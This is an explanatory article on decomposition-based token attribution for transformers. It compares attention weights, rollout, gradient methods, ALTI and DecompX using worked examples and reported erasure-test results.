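# Decomposition-based attribution for transformers: how ALTI and DecompX work, what they cost, and whether to train on them

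## What is a token attribution, and what makes one faithful?

A token attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text contributed to what a language model computed from the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that hold a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and update those vectors layer by layer. Decomposition-based attribution splits each vector into a sum of parts, one per input token, and traces the parts, or numbers that summarise them, through to the output.

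Two methods in this family, ALTI and DecompX, differ in what they carry from layer to layer. ALTI, introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022), reduces each part to a single number at each layer and multiplies these numbers across layers. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps each part as a vector of hundreds of numbers all the way to the output, which gave more faithful attributions in the paper's own tests. Whether that gain justifies keeping the full vectors, for analysing a model or for training one, depends on what "faithful" means and on what a transformer computes.

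### One phrase through a transformer

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) includes a small grammatical task that makes a good running example. A model reads "the key to the cabinets" and must predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. The verb should be singular to agree with "key", even though the nearer noun, "cabinets", is plural.

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token. Each layer then changes these vectors in a fixed sequence of steps. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps in detail.

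Attention comes first, and it is the only step at which information moves between positions. For positions $i$ and $j$, the layer compares a "query" vector computed from $x_i$ with a "key" vector computed from $x_j$ (the name has nothing to do with the word in the example). A softmax function turns the results into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, positive numbers that add up to one for each $i$. Separately, the layer multiplies each $x_j$ by learned matrices to get a value vector, written here as $f(x_j)$. The new information for position $i$ is the weighted sum

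$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j).$$

If the position of "cabinets" gives "key" a weight of 0.6, the layer adds 0.6 times the value vector of "key" to the vector at "cabinets". Each layer has several "heads" that do this in parallel with separate matrices, and the layer adds their results.

A residual connection then adds the old vector back, giving $z_i + x_i$, so attention updates a position's vector rather than replacing it. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. Another residual connection adds the network's input to its output. BERT, the text encoder used in much of this literature, normalises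 after each addition. Most current models normalise before attention and again before the feed-forward network.

After the last layer, only one vector is used for the prediction. A BERT classifier uses the vector of a special classification token at the start of the input, and a small network called the classification head turns it into one score, or logit, for each class. A text generator multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary; softmax converts the logits into probabilities. An attribution usually explains one of these numbers, such as the logit for "is".

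### Faithful and plausible

*DePass* (2025), a later method in the same family, gives the plainest definition of the task, which is to assign every token $x_i$ a score $s_i$ that indicates its influence on the output. Scores can fit this definition and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

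Suppose the model above answers "are" because it relied on "cabinets". A faithful heat map would then mark "cabinets" rather than "key", even though the verb should agree with "key". Abnar and Zuidema show what seems to be a similar case. Their model got a verb wrong, and their attribution gave high scores to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. That noun may well have misled the model.

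The confusion can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. In that case, a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations make users better at their jobs doesn't test faithfulness either. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the heat map looked better, and their decisions would improve, even though the heat maps showed nothing about how the model reached its answers.

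The usual way to test an explanation against the model is an erasure test, which deletes or masks tokens in order of attribution and measures the change in the output. Like heat maps, these tests assume that tokens contribute independently of one another, which is doubtful even for a phrase like "not good", where "not" changes the effect of "good". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat strict faithfulness as unattainable and propose judging how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input.

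Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) point out in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* that a classifier can be trained to produce human-looking attributions while still relying on other tokens.

### What attention weights leave out

Attention weights are a convenient but incomplete attribution. The model already computes them, they are positive, and they sum to one. But the layer's output is the sum of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ over the tokens $j$, and the weight is only one factor in each term. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2 to the sum, twice the length that a weight of 1.0 adds when the value vector has length 1.

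This happens in practice. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured the length of the whole product, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The separator token, which BERT's input format places between and after the passages' paragraphs, drew very large attention weights but contributed little because its value vectors were short. Across BERT's heads, the rank correlation between attention weight and value vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The short vectors would explain why earlier researchers had found that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions, a puzzling result if weights measure importance.

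The residual connection, which carries each position's old vector forward unchanged, is a larger omission from attention weights. A year later, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, the same group (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of a position's vector after the attention block comes from other tokens. They split the vector into a part from the position itself and a part from its context, then divided the length of the context part by the sum of the two lengths. For comparison, they computed the same ratio from attention weights.

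| What the measure counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights and residual connection, assumed equal | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, value vectors and actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

If we look only at raw attention weights, nearly all of a token's new vector seems to come from other tokens in the sentence. Other tokens contribute less than a fifth on average when we account for the whole attention block, though their share in individual cases in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%.

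Even this analysis leaves out the feed-forward network, and attention weights don't reflect the classification head either. For a given input, the weights are therefore the same whether one asks why the model favoured "is" or why it did not favour "are". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) criticises attention-based methods generally for this lack of a link to any particular prediction.

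### Rollout

Depth is also a problem, because after the first layer the vector at "cabinets" already contains information from "key". A weight on that position in layer four therefore applies to a mixture of tokens, not to "cabinets" alone. Methods that use only one layer, such as a heat map of top-layer attention, are called local. Global methods trace contributions through all the layers.

Rollout is the simplest global method, and Abnar and Zuidema devised it for attention weights. They average the weights over heads to get one matrix $A^l$ for each layer $l$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight position $i$ gives to position $j$. To allow for the residual connection they add the identity matrix $I$ and rescale so that rows still add up to one. Then they multiply the layers together:

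$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5\,A^l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^L \hat{A}^{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}^1.$$

Each entry of $R$ is a sum over all paths from an input token to a final position, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. For example, in the first layer of a two-layer model with two input tokens, position 1 gives attention weights of 0.2 to token 1 and 0.8 to token 2, and position 2 gives 0.6 to token 1 and 0.4 to token 2. The adjusted rows are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). If position 1 has the adjusted row (0.7, 0.3) in the second layer, its score for token 1 is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51, and its score for token 2 is 0.49.

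The formula gives attention and the residual connection a weight of one half each, in every layer and for every token. This equal weighting is an assumption, and the measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues contradict it. It implies a context share of about 48%, but they found 16% to 19%. Like the attention weights it is built from, rollout also ignores value vectors and everything after attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still finds the method useful, but describes its output as the flow that rollout encodes, not the exact course of the model's internal vectors.

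Rollout did help on the task it was built for. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict verb number, replaced input tokens one at a time with an "unknown" token, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Raw attention in the top layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had 0.71. The advantage has not carried over to every model. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran erasure tests on the text generator Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each method by how well its top-ranked tokens preserve the right answer on their own, minus how much of that answer survives without them. On factual completions, raw attention averaged over the model scored 19.21, random ranking 8.56 and rollout 2.46. On reading comprehension, averaged attention again beat rollout, 72.40 to 28.85.

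In text generators, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this biases rollout towards the start of the text unless one corrects for it, which may explain some of the reversal. Raw attention weights are flawed, but a more elaborate use of them will not necessarily do better.

### Gradients and perturbation

Other methods don't use attention weights directly. One takes the gradient of a logit with respect to a token's input vector, which measures how fast the logit would change if that vector changed slightly. The length of this gradient is the token's score. The score accounts for every component of the model, including the feed-forward networks and the classification head. But as Arras and colleagues stress, it explains how sensitive the logit is to small changes, not the logit itself.

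Gradient times input turns the gradient, which measures sensitivity, into an estimate of contribution by multiplying it by the token's vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results. The estimate fails where the model's response has levelled off. Suppose an output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though the input produced the whole output.

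Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input, then multiplying by the distance between the two. In the same example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the method attributes the full output of 1 to the input. Each explanation requires many gradient computations, and the user must choose the baseline, usually with no way of knowing which choice is right.

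Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes occlusion as masking or replacing each token in turn and recording the change in the target score. LIME and SHAP, which are better known, combine results from many altered inputs. Each altered input requires another run of the model, often on text unlike anything in its training data. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, removing only one may change nothing.

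### What to call the family

Modarressi and colleagues call methods like theirs "vector-based". Ferreira and colleagues use that label more broadly, to include raw attention weights. Arras and colleagues prefer "decomposition-based", which they reserve for methods that split the output logit itself into contributions that add up to it. These methods include layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the logit backward through the layers, and ALTI-Logit, a later extension of ALTI. Arras and colleagues class plain ALTI and rollout as attention-based. Jantsch and colleagues also group ALTI with rollout, but count DecompX as decomposition-based.

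The narrow sense reflects a real difference between ALTI and DecompX. ALTI gives each token a share of a total of one, and the shares are the same for every class, whereas DecompX's scores can show that a token counted against a class, and by how much. But DecompX extends the same split of internal vectors that ALTI starts from, and the two methods differ in how long they keep the parts intact. From here on, "decomposition-based" therefore refers to any method that splits a transformer's internal vectors into one part per input token, whether or not the final scores add up to the output. The property of adding up to the output is called completeness.

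## How does ALTI score each token's contribution?

At each layer and position, ALTI splits the attention block's output vector into one part per source position and scores each part. The block includes attention, the residual connection and the normalisation that follows. ALTI takes the split from two papers by Kobayashi and colleagues and adds its own way of scoring the parts.

### Splitting the attention block

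If head $h$ has attention weights $\alpha^h_{ij}$ and value transformation $f^h$, the attention output at position $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j).$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore swap them and collect everything that comes from position $j$ into one vector:

$$z_i = \sum_j F_i(x_j), \qquad F_i(x_j) = \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j).$$

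Suppose a layer with two heads is updating "cabinets", and the attention weights on "key" are 0.6 in the first head and 0.1 in the second. The part from "key" is then 0.6 times its value vector in the first head plus 0.1 times its value vector in the second. If the heads produce opposing vectors, they cancel in this sum, as they do in the model.

The residual vector $x_i$ goes into that position's own part. Normalisation takes a little more work. For a vector $u$ whose entries have mean $m(u)$ and standard deviation $s(u)$, it computes

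$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = \frac{u - m(u)}{s(u)} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one can subtract the mean from each part separately. Multiplying by $\gamma$ also works part by part. The standard deviation doesn't split this way, but for a given input $s(u)$ is a single number. If it happens to be 2.5, dividing the whole vector by 2.5 gives the same result as dividing every part by 2.5 and adding them up. Each part $u_j$ therefore becomes

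$$g(u_j) = \frac{u_j - m(u_j)}{s(u)} \odot \gamma,$$

with the standard deviation of the whole vector, not of the part, in the denominator. Kobayashi and colleagues, in their second paper, call this the "distributive law" of layer normalisation. The output of the block is then

$$y_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \epsilon, \qquad T_i(x_j) = \begin{cases} g\big(F_i(x_j)\big) & j \neq i \\ g\big(F_i(x_i) + x_i\big) & j = i \end{cases}$$

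where $\epsilon$ collects bias terms that belong to no token.

The parts and the bias terms add up exactly to the vector that the model computed. But the attention weights and the standard deviation depend on the tokens, and the split holds them fixed at their values for this input. So removing token $j$ would not simply subtract $T_i(x_j)$ from the output. Deleting "key", for example, would make the softmax spread its weight over the remaining tokens and would change the standard deviation, so every other part would change too.

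ALTI's decomposition credits a token for the content it supplies but not for its effect on where attention goes, which is a reasonable choice but not the only possible one. Leaving out that effect can matter a lot for BERT's separator token, which receives large attention weights but has short value vectors. Its measured contribution is small, even though its presence lowers the weights on all the other tokens.

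How biases are treated is also partly a convention. Kobayashi and colleagues include the value transformation's bias in each token's contribution, while Ferrando and colleagues omit it from their derivation of ALTI for simplicity. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same vector to the output whatever the tokens are, so nothing in the model determines which token it should be attributed to.

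### Scoring a part by its length

The obvious score for a part is its length, $\lVert T_i(x_j) \rVert_2$, which both papers by Kobayashi and colleagues use with plausible results. In BERT-base, rarer words have longer value vectors. A word's frequency rank has a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so BERT seems to reduce the contribution of common words through the vectors, not the weights. The second paper found that other tokens account for 37% of a position's new vector in the two-layer BERT-tiny but only 15% in BERT-large. In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, the share was higher for masked words, which the model has to predict from context.

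These measurements concern single layers. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022), from the group that later built DecompX, turned the lengths into scores for a whole model. It adds the layer's second residual connection and second normalisation to the split, then combines the layers by rollout. It leaves out the output of the feed-forward network, whose non-linear activation function prevents an exact split like the one above. The network still affects the scores slightly, because the second normalisation divides by the standard deviation of a vector that includes the network's output.

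Modarressi and colleagues tested which components matter by comparing several versions of the score with gradient times input on three BERT classifiers, one each for SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and HateXplain (hate speech). The figures are rank correlations.

| What the length-based score counts | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
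| Attention only | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| With the first residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| With the first residual connection and first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| With both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The third row is strange because including one more component of the real computation wipes out the agreement, and including another restores it. Modarressi and colleagues found a few extreme values in the learned scales $\gamma$ of each normalisation. These values ran opposite to each other across the two normalisations, and the group suspects that their effects partly cancel. If so, a score that stops after the first normalisation includes its distortion without the partial correction from the second.

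Agreement with gradient times input is weak evidence of faithfulness, because gradient times input has its own problems. But the collapse in the third row shows that a few dimensions can dominate a length-based score.

### Why ALTI does not use lengths

Ferrando and colleagues make two arguments against using a part's length to score its contribution. One is that two parts of equal length can point in opposite directions, so that one builds up the output and the other works against it, and length doesn't capture this difference. They support this by measuring cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Across 500 SST-2 samples, the vectors that leave the attention block tend to point in similar directions. The parts that make them up are much more scattered, with almost random directions in the first layers, so a long part may point well away from the output.

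The other argument concerns outlier dimensions, the entries of a transformer's vectors that are far larger than the rest. The usual length squares every entry before adding, which gives these large entries more weight. In a vector with one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 1, the large entry makes up about half of the sum of squares (100 out of 199), but only 9% of the sum of absolute values (10 out of 109).

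In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel found that outlier dimensions, or "rogue dimensions", often respond to particular tokens or positions, especially the full stop and the first position of the input. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, any two tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 across most layers. The averages for tokens in other positions were 0.62 and 0.56, respectively. A score dominated by rogue dimensions could therefore measure punctuation and position more than meaning.

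### Closeness to the output

ALTI answers both arguments by measuring how close each part lies to the block's output. It uses the L1 or Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences without squaring them:

$$d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ij}\big)}{\sum_k \max\!\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ik}\big)}.$$

The quantity $\lVert y_i \rVert_1$ is the distance from the output to the zero vector. The numerator therefore measures how much closer a part is to the output than the zero vector is. A part that is no closer than the zero vector scores zero. Dividing by the total makes each row of scores add up to one.

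In a toy example with two dimensions and no bias terms, the parts (5, 1) and (−1, 1) add up to the output (4, 2), whose L1 length is 6.

| | Part | Share by length | L1 distance to output | 6 minus distance | ALTI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (5, 1) | 78% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Second token | (−1, 1) | 22% | 6 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers come from comparing each entry of a token's part with the same entry of the output. An entry between zero and the output's entry adds its full size to the score. An entry with the opposite sign subtracts its size. An entry that overshoots the output's entry adds the size of the output's entry minus the overshoot. The first token's first entry, 5, overshoots the output's 4 by one, so it adds 3. Its second entry adds 1, for a total of 4. The second token's first entry subtracts 1 and its second adds 1, for a total of zero.

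Zero may be the wrong score for the second token. It pulled the first entry down, but it also supplied half of the second entry. If the next layer used only the second entry, both tokens would deserve the same score. ALTI can't account for this because it scores each part without using any information about later layers. Scoring by vector length has the same problem.

ALTI's formula can be undefined when parts cancel. Suppose the parts are (4, 2) and (−3, 0), which add up to (1, 2). The output's L1 length is 3. The first part is at a distance of 3 from the output and the second at a distance of 6, so both get zero after clipping, and the formula divides zero by zero. Euclidean lengths would give about 60% and 40%. An implementation needs its own rule for such a row.

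Rows of zeros are probably rare in trained models. Kobayashi and colleagues found that a position's own part usually dominates in BERT-base, which should keep that part fairly close to the output. Milder versions of the problem seem more likely. A part's score rises as the part grows towards the output and falls once it grows past it. A part that is exactly twice the output vector scores zero, even though it supplied more than the whole output. ALTI's score is therefore best read as a measure of how closely a part resembles the output, which works as a measure of contribution when most parts are small and few of them cancel.

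### From one layer to the whole model

The scores of layer $l$ form a matrix $C^l$ with one row per position. ALTI multiplies the matrices of successive layers:

$$R = C^L\, C^{L-1} \cdots C^1.$$

ALTI applies rollout to its own scores instead of attention weights. It doesn't need to add an identity matrix or assume a weight of one half for the residual connection, because each position's own part already includes the residual vector.

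Take a two-layer model with the tokens "key" and "cabinets", in that order:

$$C^2 C^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.66 & 0.34 \\ 0.42 & 0.58 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row describes the final vector at "cabinets". Its score for "key" is 0.42, which is 0.2 × 0.9 through the position of "key" plus 0.8 × 0.3 through the position of "cabinets". An explanation uses only the row for the position from which the model makes its prediction. In a BERT classifier, this is the row of the classification token. When Ferrando and colleagues tested BERT on whether a masked verb was singular or plural, they used the row of the mask.

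Multiplying scores across layers assumes that a mixed vector always passes on its parts in the same proportions. Suppose the first layer leaves the vector (7, 3) at "cabinets", with (7, 0) from "cabinets" itself and (0, 3) from "key". ALTI scores these parts 0.7 and 0.3. If the second layer's value transformation drops the first entry and copies the second, everything it takes from this position comes from "key", but ALTI still attributes only 30% of it to "key". ALTI can't correct this at the second layer because it has kept the score 0.3 but discarded the vector (0, 3).

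This case is plausible, because value matrices exist to let attention heads pick out some features of a vector and leave others. In the running example, a head that needs the subject's grammatical number might read exactly the small part of the vector that came from "key". The error could also build up over BERT-base's twelve layers, although some errors may average out.

### How much each choice matters

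Ferrando and colleagues tested their choices with two erasure measures. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the probability of the predicted class after deleting the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average drop when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. They ran the ablations on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, each with three review datasets (SST-2, IMDB and Yelp) and a subject-verb agreement task, for twelve model-task combinations.

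The switch from length to closeness made by far the largest difference. To isolate it, they computed closeness with ordinary L2 distance and combined both kinds of score across layers in the same way. Closeness did better on both measures in all twelve combinations. These are some of the comprehensiveness figures, with the final version of ALTI in the last column:

| Model and task | Length | Closeness, L2 | Closeness, L1 |
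|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
| BERT, subject-verb agreement | 0.273 | 0.374 | 0.372 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.266 |
| DistilBERT, Yelp | 0.093 | 0.200 | 0.237 |

The baseline was weak because it included the first normalisation but not the second, a combination that had already performed very poorly in GlobEnc's experiments. GlobEnc itself is a fairer comparison, and it reached 0.174 for BERT on SST-2, still far below ALTI's 0.300. Closeness therefore seems to work better than length on these tests, but the ablation doesn't show why. ALTI's formula takes direction into account and sets the scores of many parts to exactly zero, and Ferrando and colleagues did not test these two changes separately. Clipping alone might help by removing many small scores that would otherwise add up over the layers.

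Replacing L2 with L1 brought a smaller gain. Comprehensiveness improved in eleven of the twelve combinations, all except BERT on subject-verb agreement, and sufficiency never got worse. The gain was smallest for BERT. Ferrando and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's vectors point in more varied directions than the other models' vectors. This explanation is slightly odd, because they chose L1 to deal with outlier dimensions, not direction.

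The differences between L1 and L2 for BERT are also small compared with an unexplained discrepancy in the paper. For ALTI with BERT on Yelp, the paper reports a comprehensiveness of 0.255 in its main results but 0.221 in the ablation, where L1 and L2 differ by only 0.009.

Adding the second normalisation to ALTI changed almost nothing. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on SST-2 with ten BERT models trained from different random seeds, and report similar patterns for other models and datasets. In GlobEnc, adding it had raised the correlation from −0.21 to 0.77. Plausibly, the length-based score needs the second normalisation to undo the outliers of the first, while a score less sensitive to outliers has little need for it. If so, this result supports the outlier argument better than the comparison of L1 with L2 does.

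*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) used the scores in one layer of a German–English model to guess which words translate which, and compared the guesses with human annotations. ALTI's closeness score had the lowest error rate, at 38.8%, compared with 41.4% for lengths without the residual connection and normalisation, 42.5% for lengths with them, and 47.7% for attention weights. This comparison tests plausibility, though, and the paper warns that a faithful explanation need not look like a human alignment.

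How to split a vector and how to score the parts are separate decisions. *LaTIM* (2025) makes this explicit by drawing on both lengths and ALTI's closeness to score contributions in Mamba, a type of language model that doesn't use standard attention.

### What ALTI leaves out

ALTI measures contributions only up to the output of the attention block, so it ignores the feed-forward network. That network can't bring in information from other tokens, but it can amplify one token's contribution to a vector and suppress another's, which changes the proportions that the next layer receives. ALTI assumes that these proportions stay the same. *LIG* (Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, 2026) includes the feed-forward network by applying integrated gradients to a whole layer at once. Like ALTI, it produces a matrix of token-to-token scores for each layer, but it needs repeated gradient computations, while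 ALTI needs only quantities from the forward pass.

ALTI also ignores the classification head, so its scores are the same for every class. They describe how much each token contributed to the final vector at one position, but the head may use only a few directions of that vector.

ALTI also discards the sign of a contribution. A part that works against the block's output gets zero, the same score as a part that does nothing. A positive score shows only that a part resembles the output, not that it favours the predicted class. Suppose a model classifies the restaurant review "great food, terrible service" as negative. "Great" and "terrible" could both get high scores because both shaped the final vector, and a reader of the heat map could not tell that one of them counted against the classification.

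## How does DecompX carry each token's share to the output?

DecompX keeps the contribution vectors that ALTI reduces to scores and sends each one through the rest of the model. This avoids ALTI's error when a later step uses only part of a vector. Suppose the vector (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) from token A and (0, 1) from token B, and the next step uses only the second coordinate. ALTI would still attribute 75% of the result to A. DecompX applies the step to each part separately, which turns (3, 0) into 0 and (0, 1) into 1, so A's share is zero.

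Modarressi and colleagues do this for every component of a BERT-style classifier, including the feed-forward networks and the classification head, which ALTI leaves out.

### One layer, step by step

Let $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ be the part of position $i$'s vector that comes from input token $k$. The parts add up to the model's own vector:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}.$$

Before the first layer, no information has moved between positions, so each position's vector consists entirely of its own token's part, and the other parts are zero.

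Attention moves the parts around. If $V^h$ is the product of head $h$'s value and output matrices, then

$$z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, V^h x_{j\leftarrow k}.$$

ALTI's split is similar but treats everything that arrives from position $j$ as a single part, while DecompX tracks which original token each part came from. In "the key to the cabinets", information from "key" can reach the second-layer vector at "cabinets" by several routes. Some comes directly from the position of "key", and some was already in the vector at "cabinets" after the first layer. DecompX adds these contributions as vectors, so they can reinforce or cancel each other. Routes can't cancel in rollout because it adds products of positive numbers.

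The residual connection adds each token's old part $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ to its new part $z_{i\leftarrow k}$. As in ALTI, normalisation subtracts each part's own mean and divides the result by the standard deviation of the whole vector.

The feed-forward network multiplies each normalised part $n_{i\leftarrow k}$ by a matrix $W_1$. This splits the input of every neuron (one entry of the network's middle layer) into one number per token. After the activation function, a second matrix $W_2$ turns the results back into vectors of the usual size. The parts then go through a second residual connection and normalisation before entering the next layer.

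Once we freeze the attention weights and standard deviations at their values for this input, every step except the activation function is linear apart from any bias. The parts pass through these steps without approximation, but the activation function needs a separate rule.

### One slope for every part

BERT's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. DecompX replaces the curve with a straight line from the origin to the point $(z, f(z))$ and multiplies every token's part by the slope of that line. With biases left aside for now, the network's output splits into

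$$o_{i\leftarrow k} = W_2\big(\theta \odot W_1 n_{i\leftarrow k}\big), \qquad \theta = \frac{f(z)}{z},$$

where $z$ is the neuron's whole input, and each neuron has its own slope.

For the earlier vector (3, 1), a neuron that computes the first coordinate minus twice the second gives $z = 1$. Token A contributes 3 and token B contributes −2. GELU(1) is 0.84, so the slope is 0.84/1 = 0.84. Multiplying each contribution by the slope gives 2.52 for A and −1.68 for B, which add up to the neuron's output of 0.84.

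If GELU were applied to each part separately, the results would not add up to the neuron's output. GELU(3) is 3.00 and GELU(−2) is −0.05, which add up to 2.95. The neuron applies GELU to the total, so its output is GELU(1), or 0.84. ReLU, a simpler activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has the same problem. If the parts are 3 and −5, the neuron outputs zero, but applying ReLU to each part would still attribute an output of 3 to the first token. Using the same slope for every part avoids this because the slope is calculated from the total.

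A tangent line would also give one slope for every part, but the line through the origin handles saturation better, the problem that affects gradient times input. The tanh function in BERT's classification head levels off at 1. Suppose two tokens contribute 10 and −5 to its input, for a total of 5. The output is almost exactly 1 and the gradient is about 0.0002, so multiplying the parts by the gradient gives both tokens shares near zero. The line through the origin has a slope of 0.2 and gives the tokens 2 and −1.

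For GELU, the slope of the line through the origin is $\Phi(z)$, which lies between 0 and 1, so the activation step can shrink a part but can't enlarge it or reverse its sign. GELU's tangent has a negative slope when $z$ is below about −0.75, so using it would reverse the sign of every part there. The line through the origin is the default in DecompX's settings file on Hugging Face, which also offers the tangent and an on-off switch modelled on ReLU.

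### Biases belong to no token

BERT adds learned constants, called biases, after its matrix multiplications and normalisations, and these are the same for every input. DecompX can drop the biases, in which case the tokens' parts add up to the model's vector minus the biases' contribution, or it can divide them among the tokens.

Its default rule, AbsDot, compares the bias vector $b$ with each part $u_k$ by taking the absolute value of their dot product:

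$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot u_k|}{\sum_m |b \cdot u_m|}, \qquad u_k \;\leftarrow\; u_k + \omega_k\, b.$$

A comment in the DecompX code on Hugging Face describes this as splitting the bias by its similarity to the parts. The absolute value keeps the shares positive. Without it, dot products of 3 and −2.9 would give shares of 30 and −29 times the bias, so even a small bias could outweigh everything else.

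AbsDot makes the parts add up, but it can undo some of the precision gained by keeping vectors. It uses one share for the whole bias vector, so a token that is large in one coordinate also receives bias in the others. In the earlier example, A contributes (3, 0) and B contributes (0, 1). If the bias is (1, 1), the dot products are 3 and 1, so A receives three quarters of the bias. The new parts are (3.75, 0.75) and (0.25, 1.25). If the next step uses only the second coordinate, A is credited with 0.75 out of a total of 2, although it contributed nothing to that coordinate.

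The code doesn't apply the rule uniformly either. In the first layer, the bias of the value transformation stays inside each token's value vector, so the attention weights determine how it is divided among the tokens. From the second layer on, AbsDot divides it. Switching biases off doesn't remove this first-layer bias, so "without biases" isn't quite literal, though the effect may well be small.

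Other rules in the settings file share a bias equally, by the length of each part, or by cosine similarity, or give all of it to the classification token. Another setting carries the biases through the model as if they were an extra token. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) likewise keeps the biases in a separate running term, because they are difficult to attribute to any particular token. In the example above, the second coordinate would then be 0 from A, 1 from B and 1 from the bias. Keeping the biases separate seems the most honest way to present the result, though it leaves part of the output unattributed to any token.

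The choice of how to share out biases matters less for some newer models, which have few or no biases. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that several of them, including Llama-style models, omit the biases in their attention and feed-forward layers. The models that *DePass* studied also use a form of normalisation that only rescales the vector, with no learned shift.

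### From the last vector to a score for each class

After the last layer, DecompX uses only the parts at BERT's classification token. BERT's head multiplies that token's vector by a matrix, applies tanh, and multiplies the result by a second matrix with one row per class. DecompX puts each part through the same steps, but replaces tanh with the line through the origin. This gives each token one number per class. If the biases are shared among the tokens, the numbers for a class add up to its logit.

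DecompX's scores can be positive or negative. In "great food, terrible service", it can give "terrible" a positive score for the negative class and "great" a negative one. ALTI could not show that the two words have opposite effects. DecompX also doesn't need to summarise a final vector by its length, because the classification head turns the vector into a score.

A positive score doesn't show that a token favoured the predicted class over the alternatives, because the model's probabilities depend on the differences between logits. If a token adds 2 to the logits of both classes, it has a high score for each but no effect on the probabilities. To explain why the model preferred one class, one should subtract the token's score for the other class from its score for the preferred class.

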